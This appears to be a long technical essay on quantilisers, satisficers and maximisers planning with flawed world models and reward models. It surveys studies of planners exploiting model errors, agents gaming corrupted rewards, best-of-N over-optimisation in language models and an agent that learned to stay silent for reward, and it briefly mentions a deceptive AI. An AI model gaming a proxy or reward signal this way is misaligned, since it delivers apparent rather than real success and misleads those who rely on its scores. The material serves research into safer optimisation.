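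A model can also predict the state 50 steps ahead directly, without feeding its own predictions back in. *Beyond Myopic World Models* argues that this only shifts the difficulty, because the link between a plan and its distant result can be much harder to learn than the effect of a single step.

### Noise that looks like foresight

Beyond the prediction horizon, an accurate world model gives nearly every plan the same expected score for the remaining steps. A learned model may instead predict a specific future for each plan, and the differences between those futures are noise.

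Suppose that the 50 steps contribute equally to a plan's score, that the plans' scores are independent draws, and that the model predicts the first 12 steps correctly and invents the rest. Then only 24 per cent of the variance in the predicted scores reflects real differences between plans. A planner that picks the best of a billion plans expects a score 6.1 standard deviations above the mean but gets 24 per cent of that, or about 1.5. If the model averaged over the later steps instead, the same search would get about 3.0. The invented detail therefore halves what the planner achieves and makes it overestimate the result fourfold.

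Learned weather models show how this could happen. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares four of them with a conventional physics-based model. The learned models forecast well, but they do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences well. A planner that used one to compare two small interventions could easily mistake unpredictable effects for predictable ones.

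*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful hindcasts (forecasts of past weather) to at least 33 days, beyond the two weeks or so that meteorologists usually take as the limit. The method uses a learned model to adjust the starting conditions to reduce the forecast error. This requires knowing how the weather turned out, which a planner doesn't know. And if the learned model understates how fast small differences grow, some of the extra predictability may be a property of the model rather than the atmosphere.

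### Search finds the model's mistakes

Noise misleads a planner by chance, but a model can also have systematic faults that a search keeps finding. *RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misestimates and using them to get high predicted returns that it can't get in the real environment. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), for example, a simulated robot arm had to move a cube. The world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even after some grasps that missed it, and the planner came to rely on those grasps.

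Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens as a search goes on. They used published world models that predict a compressed description of the next camera image. In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms, and each plan consists of 25 actions. The planner uses the cross-entropy method:

1. It samples 300 action sequences and scores them with the world model.
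2. It keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
3. It samples 300 new sequences around those 30, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

Each round keeps the top tenth of plans, as a quantiliser with q = 10 per cent would. But each round starts from the plans kept in the previous one, so the selection accumulates and the planner comes to resemble a maximiser.

Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every round. On 148 Wall problems, the success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted that the plans kept improving. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, compared with 16 per cent for a task with a robot arm and a cube, and 7 per cent for TwoRoom, another navigation task.

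The cause on Wall was an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected positions, the planner solved 82 per cent of the problems. The model's ordinary test error had not revealed the problem because the test data contained the same mistake.

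Predicted differences in cost between candidate plans also became less reliable as the search continued. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two plans carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44 per cent did, so the planner was selecting mostly for prediction error.

Searching harder brought no significant gain. Simple restraints helped on Wall, but on the other two tasks they had little effect or made results worse. The table gives the percentage of problems that the final plan solved.

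| Change to the planner | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Three times as many candidates | 45 | 59 | 76 |
| Twice as many rounds | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| Each action kept within the range of the training data | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| Search stopped early | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 |

Early stopping is the closest of these to satisficing or choosing a larger q. It recovered much of the loss on Wall, but Tian and colleagues chose the stopping round by testing plans on separate problems. Designers can't do that with plans that take years or might cause a disaster.

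The round-trip check uses a second, small network to estimate the sum of the actions from the predicted states. The planner penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. The check assumes that flawed plans are less consistent with their own predictions than good ones are, and that the actions between two predicted states can be added together. It helped most where the original planner was losing many problems. For one planner that was losing few, success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

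### How common is model exploitation?

Results vary a lot between planners. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, and two of those lost none.

Some other experiments found little sign of exploitation. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum, over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were small, probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests whether a planner that follows the slope of the predicted return exploits errors more than one that samples plans. All the planners overestimated their returns, by about 2 when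 they looked 10 steps ahead and by about 2.5 at 30 steps. The planner that combined both methods overestimated no more than sampling alone. Much of the overestimation came from how the estimate of later rewards was trained, so the search wasn't the main cause.

Planners can also fail for reasons other than model error. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner looked five steps ahead in the real simulator, so it had no prediction error. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when its target was five steps away and 41 per cent when the target was twenty steps away. A larger model predicted better but couldn't plan any further. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) adds that a model trained to predict does not necessarily rank actions by how well they serve the task.

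The theoretical results are less encouraging than these experiments. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a pair of models exploitable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. When policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. This is because some small change to a policy will raise the true value and lower the predicted value, or the reverse, unless both values rise in exactly the same direction. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies.

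But the theorem only shows that a reversal exists, and it may be tiny. A second theorem gives a horizon within which no large reversal is possible. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, over all situations and actions, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. The two rankings can't disagree by more than one step's maximum reward, in both directions at once, as long as

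effective horizon ≤ 1 + 1/√δ

where the effective horizon is roughly the number of steps that count. A model with δ = 1 per cent is safe in this sense for 11 steps. To plan 50 steps ahead, δ would have to be below about 0.04 per cent.

This horizon grows faster with accuracy than the one for chaos, where each tenfold gain in precision adds only a fixed amount, but the comparison is misleading because δ measures errors in probability. A model that records positions to the millimetre and is certain of a position one millimetre off counts as completely wrong. δ is also the largest error in any situation, so a model that is very accurate in familiar situations but very inaccurate in a single unfamiliar one gets almost no guarantee.

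### Three kinds of error, three rules

How much the choice rule matters depends on how a plan's error relates to its true value. Suppose that the planner draws its plans from the base distribution. The maximiser keeps the best of a billion, the quantiliser uses q = 0.001, and the satisficer picks at random from the plans above its threshold. The table compares them in three cases:

- The scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.
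- True values and errors are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1.
- Scores are exactly right for ordinary plans, but one plan in 2,000 leads to unfamiliar states. The model scores every such plan at 8, and each is really worth −10.

Each cell gives the predicted value, then the true one.

| Rule | Pure noise | Errors as large as real differences | Unfamiliar states overrated |
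|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, threshold 2 | 2.4, then 0 | 2.6, then 1.3 | 2.5, then 2.1 |
| Satisficer, threshold 6 | 6.2, then 0 | 6.3, then 3.2 | 8, then −10 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.001 | 3.4, then 0 | 4.8, then 2.4 | 5.8, then −3.2 |
| Maximiser | 6.1, then 0 | 8.6, then 4.3 | 8, then −10 |

If the model's scores are pure noise, a quantiliser's top share is a random sample of what people do, so it causes hidden harm exactly as often as they would. The maximiser in the table has the same protection, but only because it also draws its plans from people. A maximiser that assembled a plan from the options its model happens to overrate would choose an arbitrary sequence out of the 10^50, perhaps one that nobody has ever followed.

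In the second case, the outcome under every rule is worth half its estimated value, though searching harder still improves the outcome. The satisficer's shortfall is an example of what Marks (2013) calls the satisficer's curse: someone who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold will overvalue it on average. He regards this as the most general version of the optimiser's curse.

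The last case is the dangerous one because all three rules can fail in it. Half of the quantiliser's top share consists of overrated plans. The satisficer does well with a threshold of 2 because ordinary plans meet it, but practically no ordinary plan scores 6, so if the designers set the threshold there, nearly all the plans that qualify are ones the model has overrated. A threshold protects an agent only if plans can actually achieve it, and the designers may have only the same faulty model for judging which thresholds are realistic.

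### Remedies for a faulty world model

One long-standing remedy is to train several models and compare their predictions. In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced PETS, which plans with such an ensemble. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the underlying idea as planning with a probability distribution over possible models instead of a single best guess.

As with a satisficer that checks its plan against several models, the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. In the second case above, averaging five models with independent errors raises the true value of the quantiliser's plans from 2.4 to 3.1, but only to 2.7 if half of the error variance is common to all five. On Wall, Tian and colleagues raised success from 39 to 61 per cent by penalising plans on which five predictors disagreed, while correcting the data raised it to 82 per cent. The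 penalty can miss errors when the predictors have all learned the same wrong positions.

Pessimistic scoring goes further and lowers a plan's score wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and MOReL treats a plan as having ended badly once it enters a region where the model's predictions are too uncertain.

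A maximiser can need a smaller penalty on unfamiliar states than a quantiliser or a satisficer does. In the third case above, suppose the planner subtracts 3 from every plan that leads to unfamiliar states, so that these plans score 5. The maximiser then picks the best ordinary plan, which scores 6.1 and is really worth that. The quantiliser still draws an overrated plan half the time, because 5 is well inside the top 0.1 per cent, and it needs a penalty of about 4.9 to exclude these plans. The satisficer with a threshold of 2 needs a penalty of more than 6. The maximiser needs less because it only has to rank one good plan above the bad ones, whereas the other rules have to keep the bad ones out of a whole set. This advantage disappears if the penalties are uneven, since a large search will find the unfamiliar plans to which the model wrongly assigns little uncertainty.

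Pessimism therefore assumes that the model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. Tian and colleagues tested several measures of how unfamiliar a plan's predicted states were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best measure scored 0.56 at telling failed plans from successful ones on Wall, and 0.63 on the cube task. The model predicted that nearly all the failed plans would end in states resembling the training data, because the search had selected plans that appeared to reach the goal.

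A planner can also stay near the data by searching only among plans like those in its records. *Back on Track* (2026) steers the search towards directions that the collected actions support, and reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* used a world model to choose among actions proposed by an existing robot policy, which raised the success rate from 65 to 77 per cent. This method is close to best-of-N sampling with the policy as the base distribution, and the result is encouraging for quantilisers. The method assumes that the policy already proposes good plans reasonably often.

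The plan as a whole has to stay near the data. On the cube task, limiting each action to its usual range did not reduce the share of solved problems that the planner went on to lose, because only 3 per cent of the actions were outside that range to begin with. The plans failed because they combined ordinary actions in sequences that the model mispredicted. A quantiliser that treats each decision separately has the same weakness.

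Replanning at short intervals limits how far errors can compound. With the standard limit of 10 rounds per search, the agent's first plan solved 54 per cent of the Wall problems. Letting it make a second plan from where the first had left it raised this to 88 per cent. Replanning helped much less on the cube task, raising success from 64 to 70 per cent.

Making short plans and re-planning often assumes that the first mistake can be corrected, which is true of walking into a wall but not of most disasters. It also requires an estimate of how good the situation is at the end of each short plan, and the planner can exploit errors in a learned estimate too. Short plans reduce the errors in the score, but a quantiliser that draws afresh each time it re-plans has weaker protection against the errors that remain, because its bounds on hidden harm multiply.

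Finally, designers can let the planner fail and retrain the model on the failures. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does this because its models learn from expert behaviour, while the planner proposes actions that no expert would take. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports that retraining raised success on hard cube problems from 83 to 89 per cent for one model and from 67 to 85 per cent for another. Missed grasps that appeared to work became much rarer in the first model, but it is still unknown when exploitation will recur. The method suits robots in a simulator, where failures are harmless and easy to see. It can't correct errors about hidden harms, because those failures look like successes. The survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of the usual remedies eliminates compounding errors.

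### Learning the base distribution from people

A quantiliser's limit is meant to contain errors in the score, but the limit relies on the base distribution. Nobody knows how to write down explicitly what people would do. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggests training a generative model on human behaviour instead. For example, a language model could continue a text that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. Sampling many continuations and keeping the best would make the model roughly a quantiliser.

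Taylor's limit then compares the agent with the learned imitation instead of with the people it imitates. Suppose that people would never cause a particular disaster, but the imitation gives it a probability of 10^−4. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 can raise that to 10 per cent. If the agent had drawn from people's true behaviour, the probability would have stayed at 0.

An error of that size is easy to make and hard to notice. Training rewards an imitation for giving high probability to what people did. Putting 10^−4 of its probability on something they never do lowers the average log-probability of the training data by only about 0.0001. If someone checked the imitation by drawing 10,000 plans from it, they would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disaster.

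Jermyn concludes that quantilising adds little to a generative model, because whatever makes the agent more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A single sample gives the work of an ordinary good person, but with many samples the agent might find the plan of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be one. He also thinks the computing cost is too high, since taking 1,000 samples gives only about ten bits of selection, and spending the same money on a bigger model might achieve more.

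One reply was that quantilisers are meant to be safer than agents that don't use a generative model, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than the trade-off between power and safety. That ranking seems right, because in the example, reducing q tenfold raises the possible harm tenfold, whereas the flaw in the imitation raised it from zero.

Another commenter proposed feeding the agent's best results back into the generative model, so that the ordinary work it generates gradually improves. The commenter didn't claim that this would be safer, and Jermyn didn't find it very comforting, because a smooth path could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. The limits on how much more likely a plan can become also multiply across rounds. If each round keeps the top 5 per cent and the model learns to copy those results exactly, a plan can become 20 times as likely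 every round, or 3.2 million times as likely after five.

Even choosing a prompt is a form of selection. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) describes language models as quantilisers with a very low q, equal to the chance that a person would have written the prompt. If that chance is one in a trillion, the text that follows could be a trillion times as likely as it is in human writing generally. Most unusual prompts lead to nothing harmful, but the quantiliser's guarantee is then too weak to show that.

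### What does a very accurate predictor leave to choose from?

A more accurate imitation creates another problem. A predictor that models a person extremely well may be nearly certain what they will do. The base distribution then puts almost all its probability on that plan, so the quantiliser just imitates the person.

The little variety that remains may come from the predictor's errors. Suppose it assigns 99.95 per cent probability to the plan the person would choose, and spreads the remaining 0.05 per cent over plans they would never choose. If those plans score higher, they make up half of the top 0.1 per cent, so a quantiliser with q = 0.001 picks one of them half the time.

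Designers could create real variety by changing the circumstances. They might ask the predictor what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if the person had just thought of some random word. Many plans go unchosen only because nobody thought of them, and small changes like these would bring some of them to mind. The changes can also make decisions worse. For example, someone deciding whether to wear a jacket may choose badly if the predictor is given the wrong room temperature. Drawing on many different people would also add variety, but it would include the rare dangerous ones in the base distribution.

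Records of results cause a different problem, because they mix skill with luck. One approach is to train a model on people's actions together with their outcomes, then ask it for actions that led to excellent outcomes. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* warns that this goes wrong when the agent doesn't control everything that happens. Suppose that 1 per cent of people buy a lottery ticket, that one ticket in 1,000 wins, and that nobody else gets as rich as the winners. The richest one in 100,000 people are then all lottery winners. An agent that copies their actions buys a ticket and loses 999 times out of 1,000. Taylor's quantiliser avoids this by ranking plans by expected score, but that requires a world model that estimates the odds correctly.

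### Why an imitation keeps inhuman options open

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal learner would give some probability to acts that people would never commit. They study agents that maximise a reward while keeping a small KL divergence from an imitation of trusted people. To calculate this divergence, divide the agent's probability of taking an action by the imitation's, take the logarithm, and average over the agent's actions.

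Their ideal imitator considers every computer program that might describe the people it observes and trusts shorter programs more. The proof of their main theorem runs as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the people well, and choose some simple event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until that event occurs and pursues the maximum reward afterwards. It is longer by some number of bits, D.
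3. Both programs have predicted the same behaviour so far, so no amount of past data can tell them apart. The second therefore keeps at least 2^−D times the weight of the first.
4. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to pursuing the reward at a total cost of at most D bits of divergence, however unlike the people that is.

More training data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

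For a quantiliser, the result is worrying mainly if D is small. If the extra program takes 20 bits, the imitation gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a million, which q = 0.001 can raise to one in 1,000. A program that searches for the best plan would probably take hundreds of bits or more, and a probability of 2^−200 is harmless even when multiplied by 1,000. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on that probability, so it doesn't show that the quantiliser is safe. Agents with a fresh allowance at every step are more exposed, because one bit per step over 200 steps would add up to the 200 bits needed for the switch.

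Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was another program's score of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitation that the agent had to stay close to. The agent could diverge from that imitation by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

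With 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. When another language model compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent.

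An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues guess, without measuring it, that not even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep meeting a shy student's remarks with silence, so they think the agent strayed further from people than from the imitation. The theorem requires reward-seeking strategies in general to be simple. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence would be simple whatever the reward. But it does show an agent using a small allowance to push an imitation into a self-sustaining pattern.

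Other measures of closeness can be worse. If designers limit only the total probability the agent may move, say to 1 per cent, the agent can put all of it on the highest-scoring plan, even if the base distribution gave that plan a probability of 10^−50. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the imitation is perfect.

### An imitator that asks for help

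Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every reasonably plausible description of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. Suppose a courier takes the road 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut 10 per cent under one description, and 70 and 30 per cent under another. The imitator takes the road with probability 70 per cent and the shortcut with probability 10 per cent. With the remaining probability of 20 per cent, it stops and asks a person what to do.

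If the true description is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any limit relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the people. This would restore Taylor's guarantee for a quantiliser, and the disaster that people never cause would again have a probability of 0 instead of 10 per cent.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to wait for an answer. The probability of asking falls quickly enough over time that the sum of its cubes is finite, but the agent can still ask many questions. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, it would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps. Long plans are more likely to be interrupted. An agent that asks at 2 per cent of its decisions will make 50 decisions without help only 36 per cent of the time.

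Nobody has built this imitator, because comparing every possible program is impossible in practice. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility. If all the models missed the true description in the same way, the agent would have no reason to ask.

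## What have tests of these rules found?

Researchers have tested quantilisers directly in only a few simulated tasks, but they have tested a close relative, best-of-N sampling, much more thoroughly in language models. In all these tests, the experimenters can measure both the proxy score and the true value, or a stand-in for it, so they can see where further selection stops helping.

### Copying the best human demonstrations

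Carey built three test tasks by changing the rewards in standard environments, so that the agent's score differs from what its designer wants.

| Task | Proxy score | True value | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
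| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

He used recordings of people playing Mountain Car (901 recordings), Hopper (3,835) and Video Pinball (380). To make a quantiliser, he ranked the recordings by proxy score, kept the top share and trained a neural network to copy the players' actions in them. He compared these quantilisers with an imitator trained on all the recordings, and with a maximiser trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

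The maximiser got a high proxy score and a low true score in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 1 per cent also clearly beat the imitator, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilising outperforms the baselines on these tasks overstates the result.

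Quantilising worked better in Hopper than in Video Pinball, although theory had suggested that Video Pinball would suit it best. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's limit on hidden cost applies, because the hidden part of its reward can only be a penalty. Hopper probably went better because people who lean forward also tend to hop well, so the top share contained better recordings. In Video Pinball, keeping a smaller share didn't clearly raise even the proxy score. One per cent of 380 recordings is about four games, which is very little for a network that has to learn from screen images.

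Strictly, Taylor's limit doesn't cover any of these networks, because a network copies one action at a time, with errors, and can end up in situations that no player reached. The clearest finding is that copying people gave better results than maximising the proxy. It is much less clear whether copying only the best of them also helps, since only one of the three tasks supports this and each result comes from five training runs.

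Video Pinball is also the task most like the chaotic systems discussed earlier. Much like Heninger's professional players, the maximiser kept the ball in a part of the table where it could control it. The designer objected to this trick, so this is a small example of a maximiser reaching an unwanted outcome by avoiding chaos.

### Random choice when the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that receive false rewards in some states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward.

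Without some assumption about where the false rewards are, no agent can do well. The robot can't tell which reward is false, the one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that in the worst case every agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, is at least half that of the worst agent.

They then assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt. They also assume that high rewards are common enough that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay there. It first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and remains in it. This agent is a quantiliser whose base distribution gives every state the same probability. Its fixed threshold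 also makes it a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. At least a share 1 − δ of the states pass the threshold.
2. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes too and is truly worth 0. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most f/(1 − δ).
3. Otherwise it gets at least δ, so its average true reward is at least δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

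The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees an average of (1 − √f)². The regret is then at most 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and at most 0.36 if one in 25 is. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reinforcement learner can have a regret close to 1, because it goes to the corrupt state and stays there.

Everitt and colleagues also tried the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also has one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement-learning method, set here to try a random action a tenth of the time. Its softmax version chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. The last row gives the calculated reward for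 an agent that is equally likely to choose any tile that passes the threshold.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Random choice, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random choice, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Random choice, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
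| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, choosing at random does far better than Q-learning, although the observed reward is about 0.92 for both. With one goal tile, the averages for the three thresholds differ by too much to be chance over 100 runs. They should be the same, because no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so the same tiles pass all three thresholds. The differences suggest that the program didn't choose evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile.

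The averages also don't show how much the runs differ. An agent that picks one tile and stays there ends up with either about 0.9 or about 0. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, an agent that chooses evenly among them still ends up on the corrupt tile in one run out of five. A plan that people can carry out only once would therefore have a 20 per cent chance of complete failure.

Real agents usually can't stay in one good state, so Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that choose among policies. They point out that simply picking at random from the high-scoring policies gives little protection. If one corrupt state has a high observed reward and there are many ways to reach and leave it, most of the top policies may get their reward from that state, and a random choice among them would usually lead to the same error. This matters for long plans because a plan with more decisions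 can have more variants that share one false reward. Taylor's limit still holds, but only relative to how often policies drawn from the base distribution visit the corrupt state, which may be often.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to ensure that the candidate policies get reward from different states, and to favour policies whose reward comes from many states. If a policy collects reward in 20 places, it is very unlikely that all of them are corrupt. But the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and even the small grid, with five actions on each of 25 tiles, has about 3 × 10^17 of them. They describe this version as suitable only for theory.

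Nobody has tested a quantiliser in the boat-racing game where a trained agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a quantiliser that gave up that 20 per cent might have a large range of winning policies to choose from. The example suggests that quantilising should sacrifice little score when intended plans score nearly as well as the exploit and are much more common.

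### Over-optimisation in language models

In a 2022 post, the AI company OpenAI describes best-of-N sampling as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. The method generates N answers and keeps the one scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. With WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning.

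OpenAI measures the amount of selection by KL divergence, the measure of closeness that Cohen and colleagues used for their imitating agents. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence in nats is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

so the best of 1,000 answers has a divergence of 5.9 nats. For an agent that keeps drawing until an answer passes some test, as Simon's satisficer would, it is minus the logarithm of the chance that an answer passes. If one answer in 1,000 passes, that is 6.9 nats, the same as for a quantiliser with q = 0.001. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N sampling would need about 60,000 answers to reach that divergence.

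Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in detail. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a small model's score and checked them with the large one. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fit the true score, measured from the average unselected answer:

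best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how strongly it does harm later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

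According to the best-of-N formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the true score peaked when choosing the best of 100 answers, the whole gain would be gone at about five million answers. With more answers than that, the chosen answer would be worse than one taken at random. Best-of-N sampling does damage slowly because each doubling of N adds only about 0.7 nats of divergence.

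Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce this pattern, because the true value would then keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline. For instance, the reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep scoring longer answers higher even when they are already far too long. They think the models are too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warn that the formulas may no longer hold once models can.

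They also tried adding a penalty for divergence to the reward during reinforcement learning. The penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, but the true score at any given divergence was no higher. The penalty worked like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their theoretical model assumes that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learned from M comparisons, a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, and the divergence is at most K, then

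gain in true value ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K limits what any selection of that strength can achieve. The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the agent can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The limit is therefore the usual one for the best of many normal draws. It also suggests that selection should strengthen slowly, with the divergence growing only as the logarithm of the amount of data.

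To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true score that best-of-N sampling reached at any N they tried. These peak scores closely followed √(ln M). For the smallest model, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for one based on √M.

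The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than these figures suggest, because a formula based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent. When noise changed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted the smallest model slightly better than √(ln M) did. But returns diminish severely under every formula that fitted well. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), doubling it means raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

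The model assumes that answers are independent, which is pessimistic because people train reward models in the hope that what these learn from old answers will help them score new ones. The assumption may be more accurate for long-run plans, since few records of 50-year plans exist and the results of one may be little help in predicting those of another.

### Why a penalty on divergence can fail

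A quantiliser limits how much more likely each plan can become, whereas a penalty on divergence limits only an average across plans. This difference can be decisive when scores have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the original.

One can construct it by making scores above a very high threshold t more common, so that their total probability is c/t for some fixed c. These scores add at least c to the average. They are rare in the base distribution, but under a heavy tail they are common enough that the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

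The table applies this to the Pareto distribution used earlier for errors, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. In every row, the change adds about 15 to the average score.

| Scores made more common | How often they now occur | Divergence in nats | Increase in their probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10^5-fold |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 10^7-fold |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10^13-fold |

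If these scores are errors attached to ordinary answers, none of the changes improves true value. Even under a seemingly strict limit of 0.15 nats, an agent could make scores above a million occur about once in 230 answers, which would add more than 6,000 to its average score. A quantiliser prevents this by capping probability ratios. With q = 0.001, the average error can be at most 1,000 times its size under the base distribution.

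Satisficing can make the problem worse if the target applies to the average score. An agent that gains nothing from raising its average by more than 15, and is penalised for divergence, will prefer the last row of the table because that row reaches the target with the smallest penalty. Kwa and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the reward for a higher average levels off, and conclude that all nearly optimal policies are about as good as the base model. Capping the score of each answer before averaging prevents this, as it does for Armstrong's satisficer.

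With light tails, a limit on divergence also limits the average score. If the errors are also independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit, just as raising a threshold can.

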